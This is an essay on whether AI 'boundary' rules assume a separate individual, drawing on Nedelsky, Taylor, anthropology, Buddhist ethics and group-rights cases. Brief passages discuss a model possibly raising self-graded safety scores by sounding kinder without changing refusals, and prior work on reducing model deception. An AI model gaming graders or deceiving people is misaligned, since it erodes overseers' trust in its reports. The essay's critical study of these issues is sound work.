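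Nozick's weaker proviso would hardly restrain the company. People on Earth get almost nothing from distant stars except a view of the night sky, so a company that took the whole galaxy might leave them no worse off than if everyone had stayed free to use it. If everyone were instead entitled to an equal share, the company would be taking about 12 stars from each of the eight billion people alive. The proviso was meant to protect latecomers, but it would protect them least here because they have never had the chance to benefit from what they are losing. Nozick's question about the tomato juice also applies, since it is unclear whether landing on one asteroid would give the company the asteroid, the nearby planets or the entire system.

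Giving stars to whoever arrives first also favours AIs, because an AI could spend a ten-thousand-year journey switched off, while a human crew could not survive it without extraordinary help. If AIs could own property, as Assadi proposes, some could pay for their own probes and take most of the galaxy without touching anything that belonged to a person. People who valued some of these stars more could later buy them, as the confectioner could buy the doctor's permission, but only if they had something to offer in return.

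Dividing the galaxy into equal shares would give everyone something to trade, though designers would first have to decide who gets a share. People not yet born would have none unless somebody reserved one for them. If AIs also got shares, an AI that made eight billion copies of itself could claim half the galaxy, unless the rule treated the copies as one person.

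## The person: whether boundary rules assume a separate individual

People argue about who owns a field, but nobody disputes that a woman's hand is part of her. A rule limited to bodies and minds might therefore seem to escape the trouble with property. Some critics object to that rule too, because they doubt that a separate individual is the right thing to protect. Their charge has five steps:

1. A boundary rule protects a person by keeping others out unless she lets them in.
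2. It therefore treats separation as her normal, safe condition and contact as an exception that needs permission.
3. On other views, people become and remain who they are through their relationships.
4. Protecting such people would mean protecting those relationships, sometimes ahead of anyone's separateness.
5. Boundary rules therefore protect one conception of the person, which many people don't share.

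The third step could mean that a child needs other people in order to grow up, which hardly anyone denies. It could also mean that her relationships are part of what she is, which is much more contentious, because a thing can need something that isn't part of it, as a tree needs rain.

### Nedelsky on walls and rights

Jennifer Nedelsky's *Law, Boundaries, and the Bounded Self* (1990) criticizes American constitutional law for assuming a separate individual. Robert Post's collection *Law and the Order of Culture* (1991) reprints the essay. Nedelsky's earlier *Reconceiving Autonomy* (1989) argued that feminists should keep the value of autonomy but reject the liberal conception of it.

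The essay begins with the framers of the Constitution. In the 1780s nearly every state had passed laws that relieved debtors at their creditors' expense, and the framers feared that a poor majority would keep voting to take the property of a rich minority. They treated this as the model for every threat to rights. Nedelsky thinks that protecting a few owners from everyone else is a different problem from protecting each member of a community from the community as a whole. Americans nevertheless came to picture all rights as walls around an individual. She writes that, on this picture, "the most perfectly autonomous man is the most perfectly isolated".

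She regards autonomy as a capacity that can grow or weaken. Children acquire it from parents, then from teachers and friends. Adults can also gain or lose it in their dealings with the state. For example, a woman who lives on welfare payments depends on officials, and a boundary that kept them out would also cut off her payments. They would help her more by explaining their decisions and listening to her responses. People who rely on an AI system for income or medical care are in a similar position.

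Nedelsky also discusses Andrea Dworkin's claim that if a society equates being human with having a body nobody enters, it will see women as less than human because they are entered in sexual intercourse. Nedelsky finds this convincing as an account of American society, and blames that idea of what it means to be human. She thinks adding consent doesn't fully solve the problem, because "consensual invasion is an odd concept". The same objection applies to boundary protocols if they describe every welcome touch as an intrusion excused by permission. Critch's example of paramecia is a better description, since they open to each other without invading.

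Another example is Dorothy Briggs's advice, in a manual for parents, that toddlers must own things before they can learn to share them. On this view, sharing is a favour an owner grants. Nedelsky suggests that a child could instead learn that several people need most of the things around her, and could develop a sense of herself by taking turns.

Nedelsky's most important point for AI is that boundaries also protect people from one another's demands. Someone who has violated nobody's rights can tell himself that he has done nothing wrong by ignoring the hungry. Dalrymple reasons in the same way when he says that withholding a cure is definitely not a violation. He would add separate goals to cover some of what the rule leaves out, but Nedelsky would object to treating responsiveness as an addition to a theory that is mainly about keeping others out.

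She anticipates the reply that boundaries are a way of organising relationships, as a fence affects how two neighbours deal with each other. She answers that boundaries do this badly and make the power in those relationships hard to see. The owner of a fence can exclude people only because the state will back him up, a point she credits to Hale.

Nedelsky concedes that boundaries protect people from some threats, and she wants to keep what privacy protects. An example she takes from Starhawk, a feminist writer on witchcraft, shows how hard that is to do without a boundary. A parent gives a child a box and promises never to look inside unless the child agrees. Nedelsky would rather see the box as a lesson in promises and respect than in ownership. Either way, the parent must not open it without the child's agreement, and an AI that kept the promise would treat the box just as a boundary rule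 requires. The two approaches differ in how they guide the rest of the parent's behavior. If the child stopped speaking to anyone, a parent who cared about the relationship would try to find out why, but the boundary rule gives no reason to.

### What a right to choose presupposes

The philosopher Charles Taylor, in his essay "Atomism" (1979), argued that the defenders of individual rights already rely on more than non-interference. His targets included Nozick, who starts with individuals and their rights and only then asks what they owe to a society. The argument runs roughly as follows:

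1. People who assert a right to choose one's own way of life think the capacity to choose is valuable.
2. Anyone who thinks a capacity valuable has reason to help it develop, besides not damaging it.
3. People develop this capacity only in a certain kind of society, with suitable families, schools, laws and habits of public argument.
4. People who assert the right therefore have some obligation to sustain a society of that kind.

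Taylor thought adults also need a surrounding culture to go on understanding themselves as free people. This is a reply to the possible objection that an adult can leave the society that taught him because his capacity is already fully developed. Even if one hermit could manage without that culture, the next generation would still need it.

Taylor's argument does not cover every right. A right not to suffer pain rests on the ability to feel pain, which nobody has to be taught. A boundary rule that only prevented injury could therefore avoid Taylor's conclusion. Critch's rule could not avoid it so easily, because it protects a person's own process of making decisions. An AI that taught every child badly, with their parents' agreement, might cross nobody's boundary and still leave a generation unable to decide much for themselves.

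The argument so far relies only on the uncontroversial reading of the third step, that people need others in order to develop. Some accounts of relational autonomy go further. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar collected a range of them in *Relational Autonomy* (2000), and philosophers in this field distinguish between relationships that help cause autonomy and relationships that partly constitute it. Suppose two wives have the same abilities and wishes, but one can leave the house whenever she likes while the other needs her husband's permission, which he always gives. On a constitutive view, the second wife is less autonomous, even if she is psychologically no different from the first. (Republican theorists would say much the same about the slave with the kind master.) An AI that looked only for boundary crossings would miss this difference, because it would find none in either house.

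One can accept all this and still keep a boundary rule as one principle among several. People need friends, but that doesn't make a ban on drugging them wrong. Taylor and Nedelsky give good reasons to think such a ban is not enough, but those reasons don't show that separateness is a Western invention. That claim depends on evidence about how people outside the West think of themselves.

### The anthropologists' dispute

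Clifford Geertz gave the claim its best-known form in "From the Native's Point of View" (1974), an essay based on his fieldwork in Java, Bali and Morocco. He described the Western conception of a person as a bounded, unified centre of awareness, feeling and action, distinct from other such centres and from its surroundings. He called this conception "a rather peculiar idea within the context of the world's cultures", however natural it seemed to Westerners.

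Geertz's Balinese evidence included names. Parents commonly named children by birth order and started the sequence again after the fourth child, so many people in a village had the same few names. Once a man had a child, his neighbours called him "Father of" that child, and later "Grandfather of" a grandchild. Geertz concluded that the Balinese saw a person mainly as the present occupant of a lasting position, much as theatregoers see an actor as Hamlet.

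Marilyn Strathern made a related argument about Melanesia, the islands around New Guinea, in *The Gender of the Gift* (1988). She wrote that Melanesians often picture a person as a composite of the relationships that produced her, including those between her mother's relatives and her father's. She called such a person a "dividual." In the highlands of Papua New Guinea, a husband might give away a pig that he and his wife had both worked to raise. Strathern thought that Western observers who asked which of them really owned the pig were applying their own idea of a person as someone who naturally owns what her labour produces.

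Melford Spiro replied to this kind of argument in a 1993 paper whose title asked whether the Western conception of the self was "peculiar". He thought anthropologists had exaggerated the contrast. Many of them had described a culture's public ideas about persons and assumed that people experienced themselves accordingly. His fieldwork in Burma suggested that the two can differ, because the villagers he knew believed in a lasting self and hoped it would enjoy a better rebirth, even though Buddhist doctrine there denied that anyone has one. He also objected to sorting conceptions of the self into Western and non-Western, because some non-Western conceptions differ from each other as much as from any Western one.

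Strathern's position is less extreme than her critics sometimes suggest. She wrote that Melanesians think of persons "as dividually as they are individually", which allows for both conceptions of the person.

If Spiro is right, boundary rules can at least rely on a widespread sense of self, since nearly everyone can tell her own toothache from her brother's. But two people who agree about whose tooth hurts may disagree about who should decide whether to pull it out. Names and gifts are evidence about how people settle who should decide, and Geertz and Strathern may still be right that Western habits are unusual in that respect. Even if everyone has a sense of self, a designer would need a further argument to conclude that everyone should decide alone.

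### Ubuntu and Buddhist care

Some writers on AI have tried to start from relationships instead. In *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), the computer scientist Sabelo Mhlambi drew on ubuntu, a southern African ethic often summed up in the saying that a person is a person through other persons. He argued that AI researchers had inherited a Western view that rationality makes someone a person, and that Europeans had long used this view to deny full standing to women and colonised peoples. He wanted AI governance to start from people's connections with one another.

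Starting from the family instead of the individual changes which harms people notice. Suppose a man sends his DNA to a company, which learns a good deal about his brother from it. If the man's consent is enough, nobody has to ask the brother. Under an ethic that started from the family, people would at least consider whether to ask him, although somebody would still have to decide whether he could veto the test.

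Doctor and colleagues (2022), in *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, start with the vow of the bodhisattva, a Buddhist figure who promises to seek knowledge of all things to help all beings. They connect the vow with the "cognitive light cone", the extent in space and time of a system's concerns. A tick's concerns reach a few centimetres, while a human planner's may reach across continents and decades. Someone who takes the vow commits to concerns without limit, and Doctor and colleagues argue that this links care directly to open-ended intelligence.

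The vow requires much more than non-interference does. An AI that followed it could not ignore a dying patient on the grounds that no one had crossed her boundary. But an AI that tried to know everything in order to help everybody would always have a reason to look inside people's homes and minds, which in Critch's terms is a motive for exfiltration.

Buddhism can also supply prohibitions. Zhang Yiwen, in a contribution to *Agentic AI*, uses the Buddhist precepts to identify tasks that nobody should give to AI agents. These include violence, manipulation, and simulating intimacy in ways that deepen a user's dependency and confusion. The precept of non-harm covers injuries to minds and relationships as well as bodies. Zhang understands the precepts as flexible guidance, so an AI might assist with mental health care under professional supervision but not work on people's emotions unsupervised.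 Such a list would cover harms that Dalrymple's test misses, though someone would have to judge each context.

### Loosening the line between self and other

Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, go furthest from boundary rules. They expect external rules to fail once AI is much more intelligent than the people who wrote them, and want to build four Buddhist-inspired principles into how a system understands the world:

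- mindfulness, or continuous monitoring of its own reasoning;
- emptiness, which means holding every goal and belief as provisional;
- non-duality, or seeing the division between self and other as constructed and not fundamental;
- boundless care for all beings.

Laukkonen and colleagues accept that an AI needs some model of itself in order to act, so a non-dual AI would still keep track of which robot arm it is moving. They want it to stop treating its own welfare as separate from everyone else's, so that exploiting others would make no more sense to it than exploiting itself.

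They express this in the mathematics of Friston's active inference. Their formula covers the AI's own state *s* and the state of the environment *e* together, and includes the product

p(s | e) × p(e)

They interpret this as a unified field without a separate self. But by the ordinary rules of probability, the product equals p(s, e) for any two things, such as a burglar and a house, and the two can be related without either caring about the other. Their formula for boundless care has to add a new variable, *w*, for other beings' well-being, and keeps *w* distinct from the AI's own state. So even in their formula, the AI needs to distinguish others from itself to care about them.

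When Nozick argued against sacrificing one person for another, he denied that there is a larger being of which both are parts. An AI that regarded everyone as parts of one whole might believe in such a being. Suppose one option gives Ann and Ben 3 units of well-being each, and another gives Ann 7 and Ben none. If the AI added these up as its own, it would choose the second, just as a man might give up a toe to save his foot, and it might see no need for Ben's consent. Laukkonen and colleagues could reply that care for all beings includes care for Ben in particular. But they also say that a caring system must recognise when suffering is necessary for a longer-term goal, as in raising a child. Without some rule about consent, the AI would make that judgement on Ben's behalf.

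To test whether the principles could improve current systems, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 100 prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark of harmful requests. The model answered each prompt in seven conditions, one with no added instructions and six in which they first asked it to reflect on contemplative ideas. In the non-duality condition, for example, they told it that self and other are not fundamentally separate and asked it to consider everyone its answer would affect. GPT-4o also graded the answers from 0 to 100.

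| Instructions | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4 | – |
| Emptiness | 64.7 | 5.2 |
| Questioning its own assumptions | 68.9 | 9.4 |
| Mindfulness | 69.4 | 10.0 |
| Non-duality | 71.3 | 11.8 |
| Boundless care | 71.6 | 12.2 |
| All four principles | 74.7 | 15.3 |

Every gain except the one for emptiness was statistically significant. The gain from all four principles was about 0.96 standard deviations, which is large by the usual conventions.

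The grading makes these figures hard to interpret. Wisdom, empathy and constructive guidance made up 40% of the score, and the instructions more or less told the model to show those qualities. If the non-duality instructions had raised the marks for those three qualities by 30 points and changed nothing else, the total would have risen by 0.4 × 30 = 12 points, slightly more than the gain in the table. The model could have gained that much by sounding kinder while refusing the same requests. The experiment also had no control with ordinary advice to think carefully about other people, so we can't tell whether weakening the line between self and other caused the gain.

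One of the published examples even suggests the opposite. A man asked for psychological tricks to stop his girlfriend from leaving him. With all four principles in its instructions, the model told him that the two of them were not truly separate, then urged him to honour her freedom. Without those instructions, it had also left the decision with her, telling him to respect her autonomy because everyone has the right to make their own decisions.

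Spiro's villagers give another reason for caution, since they had heard the doctrine of no-self all their lives and still believed in a self. A language model could likewise learn to talk about non-duality without behaving any differently. Laukkonen and colleagues recognise that a model might comply only superficially, and hope to move from prompts to training and new architectures. They point to earlier work in which making a model's internal processing of "self" and "other" more alike reduced deception. That evidence is more relevant than the prompting experiment because the earlier work changed the model internally.

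A more conventional approach leaves the agents separate and changes what they gain from cooperating. *CoopEval* (2026) compares ways of doing this with language models in four social dilemmas, games in which each player does better by being selfish but all do worse if everyone is. Recent models consistently made the selfish choice when they played only once, whether or not they reasoned first, so the problem Laukkonen and colleagues are working on is real. But *CoopEval* looks for ways to make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish players, which don't depend on what a model believes about the self.

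### How defenders of boundaries can answer

Critch can reply that Nedelsky is objecting to walls, whereas his boundaries consist entirely of perception and action, the places where a system and its surroundings affect each other. Nedelsky approves of a similar image from the theologian Catherine Keller, who writes that skin connects people to the world instead of separating them from it. Critch's definition also doesn't single out individuals, since it can also apply to a cell, a social group or a state. When Zarncke's program searched data for boundaries, it kept merging agents that interacted a lot. That result may fit Strathern's view of the person better than the liberal view.

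The preference for individuals comes in when someone decides which boundaries an AI should protect, so the rules can favor individuals even if the mathematics behind them does not. Some advocates state this preference openly. Lakin's *Popular conceptions of “boundaries” don't make sense* (2024), for example, appeals to "the natural boundaries that exist between individuals".

Defenders can also argue that relationships need separate parties. If a man can't refuse his friend anything, he is closer to a servant than a friend. Starhawk's child can trust the parent partly because the parent could open the box but doesn't. Someone who puts relationships first may reply that children learn to refuse only because adults take their refusals seriously. Children probably do learn this way, but that is no reason to take away the power to refuse.

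The most practical reply is that people in communal societies also resist assault and invasion. Strathern worked among people in the Mount Hagen area who fought wars and made large payments to settle killings. Even if persons are composites of relationships, these people still treated killing as a harm. But the payments went to the dead man's group, which suggests a different view of who had been wronged. Nozick thought a murder victim could not be compensated, but if the victim is partly the group, payment can compensate for some of the damage. People may therefore agree to ban killing but disagree about whom the killer has wronged, and an AI enforcing the ban would need to settle that question before it could arrange compensation.

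None of these replies addresses the complaint that people can rely on boundaries too much. A commenter on Critch's definition suggested that boundaries have been so useful for getting along that people now treat them as ends in themselves, and that overusing them makes people lonely. The commenter compared this to discovering that cars are an excellent way to reach places and then never getting out of them. The commenter also objected to treating an open boundary as unusual, as if it were strange for drivers to leave their cars.

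The commenter proposed asking instead which boundaries would be effective in a given situation and for a given goal. For example, two people locked in a tiny closet can't maintain personal space and have to find another way to get along. Another reader replied that these weren't boundaries in the relevant sense, because boundaries are not things people set up.

That exchange shows that designers have to choose between treating boundaries as facts about how influence travels and letting people draw them to suit their purposes. With the first approach, an AI can look for boundaries without a goal in mind, but it may enforce more separation than people want. The second makes the closet and the friendship easier to handle, but someone has to choose the purposes. It would also give up the first test of neutrality, that an observer can find boundaries without making value judgements.

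### An elder whose children decide

Elena, a hypothetical patient, is 81 and has three grown children. A scan shows that she has cancer, and chemotherapy might give her a few more months. In her family, the children receive a parent's medical news and decide together, as Elena and her brothers did for their own father. The hospital uses an AI that can withhold information or stop a treatment. Its actions depend on what its designers told it to protect.

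| What the AI guards | Elena is content for her children to decide | Elena wants to stop treatment and her children don't |
|---|---|---|
| Elena's own boundary | It lets them decide once she has told it so | It stops the treatment |
| The family's boundary | It prevents the doctors from going round the children | It accepts whatever the family's usual process produces |
| The relationship | It leaves the arrangement alone if she can speak up within it | It brings them together to talk, and needs a further rule if they still disagree |

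An AI that protects Elena's own boundary can respect her family's custom, because she can allow it to give her results to her children instead. Getting her permission is difficult, though. If the AI asks her the day after the scan whether she wants to hear the results or leave them to her children, she will guess that the news is bad. She may also have wanted to avoid the question altogether. The hospital could reduce the problem by asking every patient on admission, before anyone knows the results.

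The AI could not safely guess her answer from her background. In *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy*, Leslie Blackhall and colleagues (1995) surveyed 800 older people in Los Angeles and found that 65% of European Americans but only 28% of Korean Americans thought the patient should make decisions about life support. An AI that left these decisions to every European American patient and to no Korean American patient would go against the views of about a third of the first group and more than a quarter of the second.

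An AI that guards the family's boundary never has to ask Elena anything. It also would not notice if her eldest son had frightened everyone else into agreeing, because that happens inside the boundary. (What an AI should do when a group harms its own member is a problem well beyond families.)

Guarding the relationship requires the most knowledge of these options, though it also sounds like the best one. The AI would have to work out whether Elena is quiet because she trusts her children or because she has given up. A nurse who has known the family for months might be able to tell. For the AI to find out, the family might have to let it listen to their conversations, and it would then need a view about what a good family is like.

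A designer could reasonably choose to protect Elena's own boundary and let her hand over the decision for as long as she likes. This gives most such families what they want without requiring the AI to judge them. But Elena can take the decision back at any time, so her children hold it only as long as she allows. Her son might object that it was never hers alone to hand over. If she changes her mind, no version of the rule can satisfy both of them, and the best reason for siding with Elena is that she is the one who would get the needle.

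That reason weakens if Elena develops dementia. Suppose that two years later the treatment has worked better than expected, but she can no longer follow what the doctors tell her. She can still pull her arm away from a needle, but she can't say what she would want. Her children remember what she said about her father's last months. She eats when her daughter feeds her, but not when a stranger does. An AI that kept her family away to protect her would lose its best evidence of what she wanted, and she might stop eating.

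## Groups: which boundary prevails when one lies inside another

Elena, her cells, her family and her country all have boundaries by Critch's definition, and these boundaries are mostly nested. A firm can also meet the definition if market reports serve as its perceptions, orders serve as its actions, and its managers make the decisions that keep it in business.

Critch intended this breadth. *Encultured AI Pre-planning, Part 1* (2022), from his company, extends the principles for respecting boundaries across "scales of organization". Its examples range from cell membranes to states and include the line between accepted and taboo topics. Dalrymple roughly agrees. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Lakin asked him whether he meant the boundaries of humans, to some degree those of plants and animals, and maybe those of nations and institutions. He answered "yes, to first order".

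In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), an edited conversation with the language model Claude, Kulveit treats a collection of people as an agent if it makes sense to explain its behaviour by beliefs and goals of its own. A corporation usually passes this test, but a crowd in a shopping centre doesn't. A commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* raised the harder case of a company whose staff all work remotely, where the only clear membranes are those of the employees' bodies.

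The definition does not rank these boundaries. *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group* observes that game theory focuses on "horizontal" relations between agents rather than "vertical" ones between a composite agent and its parts. Kulveit thinks researchers still lack good mathematics for vertical relations, including conflicts between levels and cases where the whole gains agency at its parts' expense.

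Dalrymple's treatment of cancer implies a ranking. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* suggests that the AI would leave a tumour alone because it grows inside the person's boundary. The person's boundary would then take priority over the boundaries of the healthy cells that the tumour destroys. By the same reasoning, an AI would ignore a murder because it happened within a village's boundary. Dalrymple clearly doesn't want that, since he expects boundary rules to prevent deaths from violence. His phrase "existing sentient beings" could explain the difference, because people can feel and their cells presumably can't. But sentience would then determine the ranking, and Critch's definition doesn't include it.

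### A member who wants to leave

Hannah, a hypothetical 24-year-old woman, lives in a farming community of 300 people. The elders read all incoming post, forbid phones and keep the gate locked. An AI from an outside company runs the community's pumps and electric locks, and its designers have told it to respect all boundaries. Hannah asks it to pass on messages from her sister, who left years ago, and to open the gate.

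If the AI helps her, it overrides the community's control over what comes in and who leaves, and so crosses the community's boundary. If it refuses, the elders continue to confine her, which probably violates her own boundary by Dalrymple's test, as sealing her house in concrete would.

Measuring infiltration doesn't settle the conflict, and for the messages the result even favours the elders. Suppose the sister sends a yes-or-no answer that nobody in the community could have predicted, which is one bit. It reaches Hannah through her senses, so her own infiltration is 0. But it bypasses the elders, who are the community's channel for outside news, so the community's infiltration is 1 bit. Confiscating the message would put nothing into Hannah, so it would also count as 0, which leaves the sister's message as the only violation by this measure.

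A modeller could instead treat every member's eyes and ears as part of the community's perception, and the community's infiltration would then also be 0. But the more thoroughly the elders censor the post, the better the data fit a boundary that information can enter only through the elders. The groups that control their members most therefore have the clearest boundaries by this measure.

The designers need a priority rule, and the simplest puts individuals first. Under this rule, the AI delivers the messages and opens the gate. The rule assumes that each member may leave the community whatever the others want. Liberal philosophers support this ranking with Will Kymlicka's distinction between external protections, which shield a group from outsiders, and internal restrictions, which a group imposes on its own members. Boileau, in a paper for the Western Political Science Association, explains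 that for liberals a collective right is valid only if it serves individuals' autonomy or some good essential to their well-being. On this view, a group may not use such a right to force a practice on its members. An AI following this view could keep a mining company off the community's land and still let Hannah out.

To put the community first, the designers would have to think it can have rights against Hannah. *Group rights and shared interests* shows how much this assumes. If a group's right is one that its members hold together, Hannah is among the holders, so a right to keep her in would be partly a right against herself, which philosophers usually assume nobody can hold. The other 299 might claim a right without her, but she would then be outside the group that held it, and the case would involve 299 people confining another person rather than one boundary inside another.

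The community therefore has to be an entity distinct from its members. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights*, some defenders of group rights give groups a moral standing like a person's. Newman (2013), in *Value Collectivism, Collective Rights, and Self-Threatening Theory*, discusses the legal theorist Miodrag Jovanović's related view that some groups exist before the law recognises them and have interests that don't reduce to those of their members. Newman considers this view as a basis for minority education rights, Indigenous rights and collective bargaining.

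A small language shows the appeal of this view. Each speaker might be better off switching to a larger language, yet something seems lost if they all do. But even if a community has its own interest in surviving, a defender of the group-first rule needs a separate argument that this interest outweighs Hannah's interest in leaving.

The AI could try to avoid the choice by doing nothing, which would be consistent with a side constraint on its own acts. But this assumes that it owes people only restraint, even when someone else is confining them. Doing nothing is also hard to define for an AI that already runs the locks. If it stops operating them, the gate will stay shut or swing open depending on how an engineer designed it to fail. Even replying "I can't help you" would send in an outside message that the elders haven't approved.

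A guaranteed right to leave is a more promising compromise. The elders would make the rules inside, and the AI would open the gate for any adult who asked to leave. The community would keep its boundary against outsiders and its customs for everyone who stayed. This assumes that people can judge whether to leave and can manage elsewhere. If the elders have told Hannah that the cities are in ruins, she can't judge well without her sister's messages. The right to leave therefore seems to require at least some right to hear from outside.

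She would also need something to live on. A Hutterite colony expelled some men after they joined another church, and they sued for a share of its assets. In 1970 Canada's Supreme Court refused because the colony's members had agreed to own everything in common. Giving Hannah a share would make her right to leave more useful, but if enough people left, the rest might lose the farm. The compromise also does little for a nine-year-old who wants to go. It still puts individuals first, though only in the decision to leave, where Hannah's wish overrides the community's.

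Some participants in the discussion of Lakin's post hoped to derive the ranking mathematically. One wanted a general measure that would detect friendships, companies and cities as well as people, and would give individual humans most of the weight without designers having to specify it, but nobody produced such a measure. Another asked why the designers shouldn't just specify the weight. The first accepted that as a possible backstop, but worried about dogs and about people outside whichever group the designers chose to protect. The critic who commented on Lakin's compilation and imagined an AI abandoning a helpless humanity also doubted that any single prohibition could resolve conflicts between so many levels.

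### A person and that person's cells

Cederborg thinks putting the group first would be disastrous if a powerful AI did it for all of humanity. He argues in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that even if the AI understood perfectly what each person wants, doing what the group wants could be terrible for its members.

His first example is majority rule. Under the Condorcet criterion, an option that would beat every other option in a one-on-one vote must win. Suppose 51% of people agree about everything and mildly prefer that the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. An AI that met the criterion would hurt them. Human majorities rarely go that far, partly because they would risk a civil war, but a sufficiently powerful AI would remove that risk.

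Taking strength of feeling into account can make things worse. One method rescales everyone's utilities to have the same variance across all the options, then adds them up. Cederborg imagines Bob, who wants one option and considers all the others equally bad. If there are *N* options, rescaling makes Bob's favourite worth about √N more to him than any other. For someone whose utilities are spread evenly, the gap between best and worst is only about 3.5. With 10²² options, Bob's preference counts for about 100 billion, so he would outweigh eight billion such people, whose preferences against him could total at most about 28 billion.

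A third design has delegates bargain on everyone's behalf, assuming that a random draw will decide whose wishes prevail if they fail to agree. This gives an advantage to anyone who wants others to suffer. Suppose Bill has one chance in a billion of winning the draw. The others can ignore him if he would impose an outcome that each of them rates at −1. But if they rate it at −10 billion, each of them faces an expected loss of 10, and they will make concessions to avoid it.

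Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed this design as a version of coherent extrapolated volition. According to a note now on the Arbital page about the idea, Cederborg is correct and the procedure gives such people a "potentially fatal amount of power". A reader quotes the note under *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*.

Cederborg compares a group and its members to a person and that person's cells. In Cederborg's example, Gregg wants to upload his mind to a computer and leave no living cells behind. An AI that did what Gregg wanted would kill every cell in his body, so it would be a mistake to infer from their deaths that the AI had misunderstood him. Cederborg thinks people make a similar mistake when they assume that an AI that hurt individuals must have misunderstood what humanity wanted. A group and an individual are different kinds of thing, so what one wants may be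 very bad for the other.

The comparison supports that conclusion, but it doesn't establish whose interests should prevail. Most people would let Gregg sacrifice his cells, and someone who put the community first could say that the community may likewise sacrifice Hannah. Cederborg's readers reject this because Hannah can suffer and a skin cell presumably can't. The comparison therefore needs a premise about what makes a being matter.

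Cederborg also points out that Gregg already wants things before anyone works out what he would want on reflection, whereas billions of people want nothing as a group until somebody chooses a rule for settling their disagreements. Different rules produce groups with completely different wishes. So only the entity that a rule creates can complain on humanity's behalf that the rule has misrepresented humanity.

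This is convincing for humanity as a whole, but less so for Hannah's community, which already has a way of making decisions, or for a firm with a board. The contrast with individuals is also less sharp than Cederborg suggests. Kulveit describes people as having parts that want different things, and says that some people run an "internal dictatorship" that suppresses many of their own motives. He wants a theory that can express what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts. Still, a person's conflicting motives share one body and one life, while Hannah could leave the community and live without it.

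Cederborg's remedy is the protection he wanted for Steve, which gives each person a meaningful say over the AI's preferences about them. He argues that no AI can give people this and also do whatever the group wants. Suppose Dave likes cracking his knuckles and wants to keep liking it, while everyone else wants the AI to alter him so that he no longer enjoys it. Dave and the others agree about everything else, and nobody cares about autonomy as a principle. The AI would have to alter Dave to obey the group, but leave him alone to give him a say over its preferences about him.

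### Unborn, dying and digital beings

A rule that puts individuals first requires designers to know who counts as an individual. Miyazono asks when a foetus or baby gets its own boundary. Critch's measure gives no threshold that would answer this, and biology may not offer a clear one either. Noema's *The Space Of Possible Minds* describes the path from an egg cell to a self-aware mind as gradual, with no clean dividing line.

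A foetus also lies inside another person's boundary, so the ranking matters as much as the threshold. If the outer boundary prevails, the pregnant woman decides. If the innermost individual prevails, the answer depends on whether the foetus is an individual yet. The rule that freed Hannah from her community could therefore restrict a pregnant woman if its designers believed that individuals begin at conception. Even then it need not, because someone can believe that a foetus has a boundary but deny that this entitles it to use another person's body. Dalrymple's wording would make sentience the threshold, which some people would accept and others would reject.

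The answer to Miyazono's question about euthanasia depends on which system the boundary protects. If it protects the living body, a lethal injection violates it whatever the patient says, but if it protects the patient as someone who makes decisions, her settled request permits the injection. The two systems occupy the same space and usually need the same things, so designers could overlook the difference until a patient asked to die. A third boundary may be involved, because Miyazono mentions the sovereignty of communities, and a community might forbid what the patient and her doctor have agreed to.

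Digital minds would make it harder to count individuals. Lakin suggests in the dialogue that other agents are sovereign to an observer only to the extent that the observer lacks information about their internal state. If someone had a detailed scan of a person's brain and could simulate it, he thinks, "the boundaries abstraction falls apart". This goes further than Critch's definition, in which a boundary depends on how influence travels, not on how much an observer knows. A person whom an AI can predict perfectly still sees through her own eyes and acts through her own hands. If Lakin were right, an AI system would have less reason to respect a person's boundaries as it came to understand her better.

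Suppose Gregg uploads himself and makes a thousand copies, and one of them wants to stop working with the rest. Functional decision theory tells an agent to choose as if it were setting the output of the procedure it follows. Critch notes that an agent following this theory treats everything running the same procedure as itself. On that view the thousand copies share one boundary, and the dissenter looks like a faulty part. But a copy that wants to leave is no longer making quite the same decisions as the others, which is a reason to count it separately. Critch acknowledges that the theory does not settle how two nearly identical programs would decide whether they are the same.

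If two uploaded minds agree to merge, neither will be there afterwards to withdraw permission. Only the merged mind could object, and it may be glad to exist. An AI protecting the original boundaries would therefore have to judge the agreement before the merger, and might have to decide whether each mind is giving up its separateness or ending its life.

### Who can suffer and who can decide

A defender of putting individuals first can argue that the ranking rests on facts about what individuals and groups are like, rather than on a liberal picture of the person:

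1. Only a being that can suffer, or make decisions of its own, can be wronged for its own sake.
2. People can do both.
3. Communities, firms and states cannot suffer, and they decide only through their members.
4. Crossing a group's boundary therefore wrongs somebody only if it wrongs one or more individuals.
5. When the boundaries of a group and a member conflict, an AI should consider only what happens to individuals.

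The third premise is better supported for suffering than for decisions. A firm may follow a policy that none of its staff would have chosen, and under Kulveit's test it is often reasonable to attribute goals to the firm itself. But nobody has found anything in a firm, other than its people, that feels pain when the firm goes bankrupt. The first premise is a value judgement, but people from many traditions could accept it. For example, a Buddhist who denies that there is a lasting self can still hold that suffering matters wherever it occurs.

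Even if all five steps are right, they don't show that the AI should open the gate. The other 299 members are individuals too. Hannah's parents may grieve for years, and if she is the only nurse, somebody may die. An AI that added up everyone's suffering might keep her in. To justify letting her out anyway, it also needs the premise that where Hannah lives is her decision, even if others suffer more from it than she gains. Facts about suffering don't establish this. Her ability to decide supports it, but her parents can make decisions too, so the argument still needs a reason why this one is hers.

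Critics who see a liberal assumption here therefore have a good case, but they need more than the claim that relationships make people who they are. Hannah's upbringing may have shaped her completely without giving the elders a right to keep her. The critics could argue that the community has a standing of its own, as Jovanović does for some groups, and that its survival can outweigh a member's wish to leave. Or they could argue that her family and neighbours have claims on her because of the life they have shared. The second argument doesn't require the group to have interests of its own, and most people accept a modest version of it, since they think a parent may not walk away from a small child. The critics would have to explain why the claims on Hannah, who has no children, are strong enough to justify a locked gate.

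Critics can show that the rule isn't neutral without defending the locked gate. They could want the AI to free Hannah and still maintain that it would be enforcing a liberal principle against people who reject it. The elders could accept every fact about who feels pain, including that the community feels none, without accepting that Hannah alone should decide whether she stays.
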